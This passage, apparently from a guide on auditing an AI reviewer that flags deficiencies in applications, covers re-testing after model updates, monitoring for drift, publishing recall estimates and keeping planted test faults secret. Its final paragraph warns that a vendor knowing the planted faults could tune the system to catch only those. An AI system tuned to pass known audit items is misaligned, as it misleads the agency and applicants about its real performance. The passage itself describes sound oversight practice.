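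After a change to the AI reviewer, the agency can first run the new version on closed files with known answers, which will reveal a large drop in performance within days. It then needs a new random sample of live items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain that if developers have used an audit's results to improve a system, the same results can't show that the improved system works. Developers can still learn from the misses found in earlier samples.

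Some changes are gradual and unannounced, so the agency should also check at regular intervals. Between full audits, it can track the number of flags per application and compare the AI reviewer's average probability with the share of deficiencies in a small monthly sample. A sudden change in either is a good reason to bring the next audit forward, though it doesn't prove that the AI reviewer has got worse, because applicants may have changed.

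### What an agency could publish

An agency could publish a statement like this, using the numbers from the first example: "The AI reviewer examined 1,000 items and flagged 70, 40 of them correctly. Experts read a random 300 of the 930 unflagged items and found 3 deficiencies. We estimate that the reviewer flags 81% of deficiencies, with a 95% interval of 63% to 93%."

It should add the model version and dates, the thresholds, the calibration plot, and separate results for major deficiencies and small applicants. Farahat also recommends publishing how often the readers agreed before they settled their differences. Applicants could then see how much to trust a flag, and outside researchers could see whether the agency had looked for misses.

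The agency should keep its planted faults secret, because a vendor that knew them could train the AI reviewer to find those faults and little else. It should also combine results for groups with only a few firms, so that nobody can work out which company's application was deficient.
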